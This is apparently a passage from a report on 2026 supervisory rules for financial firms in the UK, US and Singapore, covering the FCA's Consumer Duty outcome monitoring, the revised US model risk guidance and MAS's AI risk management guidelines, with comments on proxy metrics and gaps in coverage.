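But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding errors. A customer cannot challenge a decision without knowing what it was based on, and a vendor can fairly complain if it loses a contract over a test it was not allowed to inspect. A reasonable compromise is to publish what the bank measures and how it calculates each metric, keep the current test cases secret, and release them once the bank has replaced them. Supervisors should be able to see everything, since U.S. Bank also kept some metrics secret.

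### What supervisors require

Supervisors in the UK, the United States and Singapore issued new texts on these matters in 2026. Anti-money-laundering programmes have separate rules, and FinCEN has proposed rewriting the US ones.

| | UK Consumer Duty | US model risk guidance | Singapore AI guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Outcomes for retail customers, whatever the technology | Quantitative models, mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets | All AI at all financial institutions |
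| Generative AI and AI agents | Covered if they affect retail customers | Excluded | Included |
| Status | Binding rules | No enforceable standards | Supervisory expectations, in phases from October 2027 |

**United Kingdom.** The Consumer Duty requires financial firms to monitor whether retail customers get good outcomes, find the causes of any harm and address them. It has applied since July 2023, and since July 2024 to products no longer on sale. Each firm must report the results of its monitoring, and any actions needed, to its governing body, according to *Consumer Duty board reports*, the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) review of the first reports from 180 firms. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes observations in relation to consumer duty board reports* (2026) describes the FCA's comments on the second round of these annual reports.

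For *Outcomes monitoring* (July 2026), the FCA examined board reports and surveyed 56 firms. It warns that collecting data and listing metrics "will not, by itself, show whether customers are receiving good outcomes". Some firms used measures of activity, such as conversion rates or the number of reviews completed, as proxies for outcomes without defining a good outcome. Many set thresholds they could not clearly explain. One firm had agreed steps to stop its live chat from passing customers around, but later evidence showed that the problem persisted. The FCA found stronger evidence where firms had tested whether a remedy reduced repeat contacts and unresolved problems.

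The review praises a firm that checks at least once a year that its targets are not too easy and still reflect the main risks to customers. This addresses both gaming and drift, although changing targets annually makes it harder to compare one year with the next.

Some of the FCA's examples of good practice themselves rely on proxies. One firm added an AI chat service to direct customers to the right team, and its average resolution time fell from four days to under three hours. The review does not report whether customers agreed that their problems were solved. Another firm changed how it verified customers' identities, and its pass rate on anti-money-laundering checks rose by 5%. The rate could have risen because the new method was better at recognising honest customers or because it was easier to deceive. The firm would need to test the method on false identities to find out which.

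**United States.** On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, along with a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announces the same text, describes outcomes analysis as comparing a model's output with real-world outcomes. If the two differ persistently by more than the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. The supervisors apply the same principles to vendors' models, even when the vendor will not reveal its code or data.

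They also mention conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models, but they do not require separate departments. In their view, the quality of a validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its departments. This gives small banks some flexibility, but it would also let a bank argue that a review by the developer's own colleagues was rigorous enough. U.S. Bank is an example of how such a review can turn out.

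The guidance doesn't solve the hardest problem in detecting money laundering, which is that a bank has no outcomes for customers it never investigated. It allows the method of outcomes analysis to depend on what data a bank has, and it doesn't set a minimum recall or call for random audits of unflagged customers.

The guidance also excludes many of the systems banks now use. It leaves out generative AI and AI agents, such as a service bot built on a language model or a model that writes case narratives, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, which may leave out many traditional monitoring rules. The supervisors still expect a bank's general risk management to cover such tools. Ignoring the guidance will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism, but unsafe practices or violations of the law still can. According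 to the accounting firm KPMG, the agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They cover generative AI and AI agents, as Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* notes. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) summarises the main expectations. Institutions should make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, and control the risks of third-party AI. They may adapt their approach to the level of risk.

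The life-cycle controls in the Monetary Authority of Singapore's (MAS) AI risk management guidelines bear most directly on metrics, but they are among the last parts to take effect. Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management* lists four areas in the November 2025 draft: oversight, risk management systems, life-cycle controls, and capability. The draft's controls included testing, monitoring and human oversight. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that institutions should meet the first two main sections of the final guidelines from October 2027 and the other two, which contain the life-cycle controls, by October 2028. MAS also intends to consult the industry in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance.

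A bank in Singapore that updates its bot as often as the Chinese lender updated its AI caller will have replaced the bot several times before MAS expects the full set of controls to be in place.
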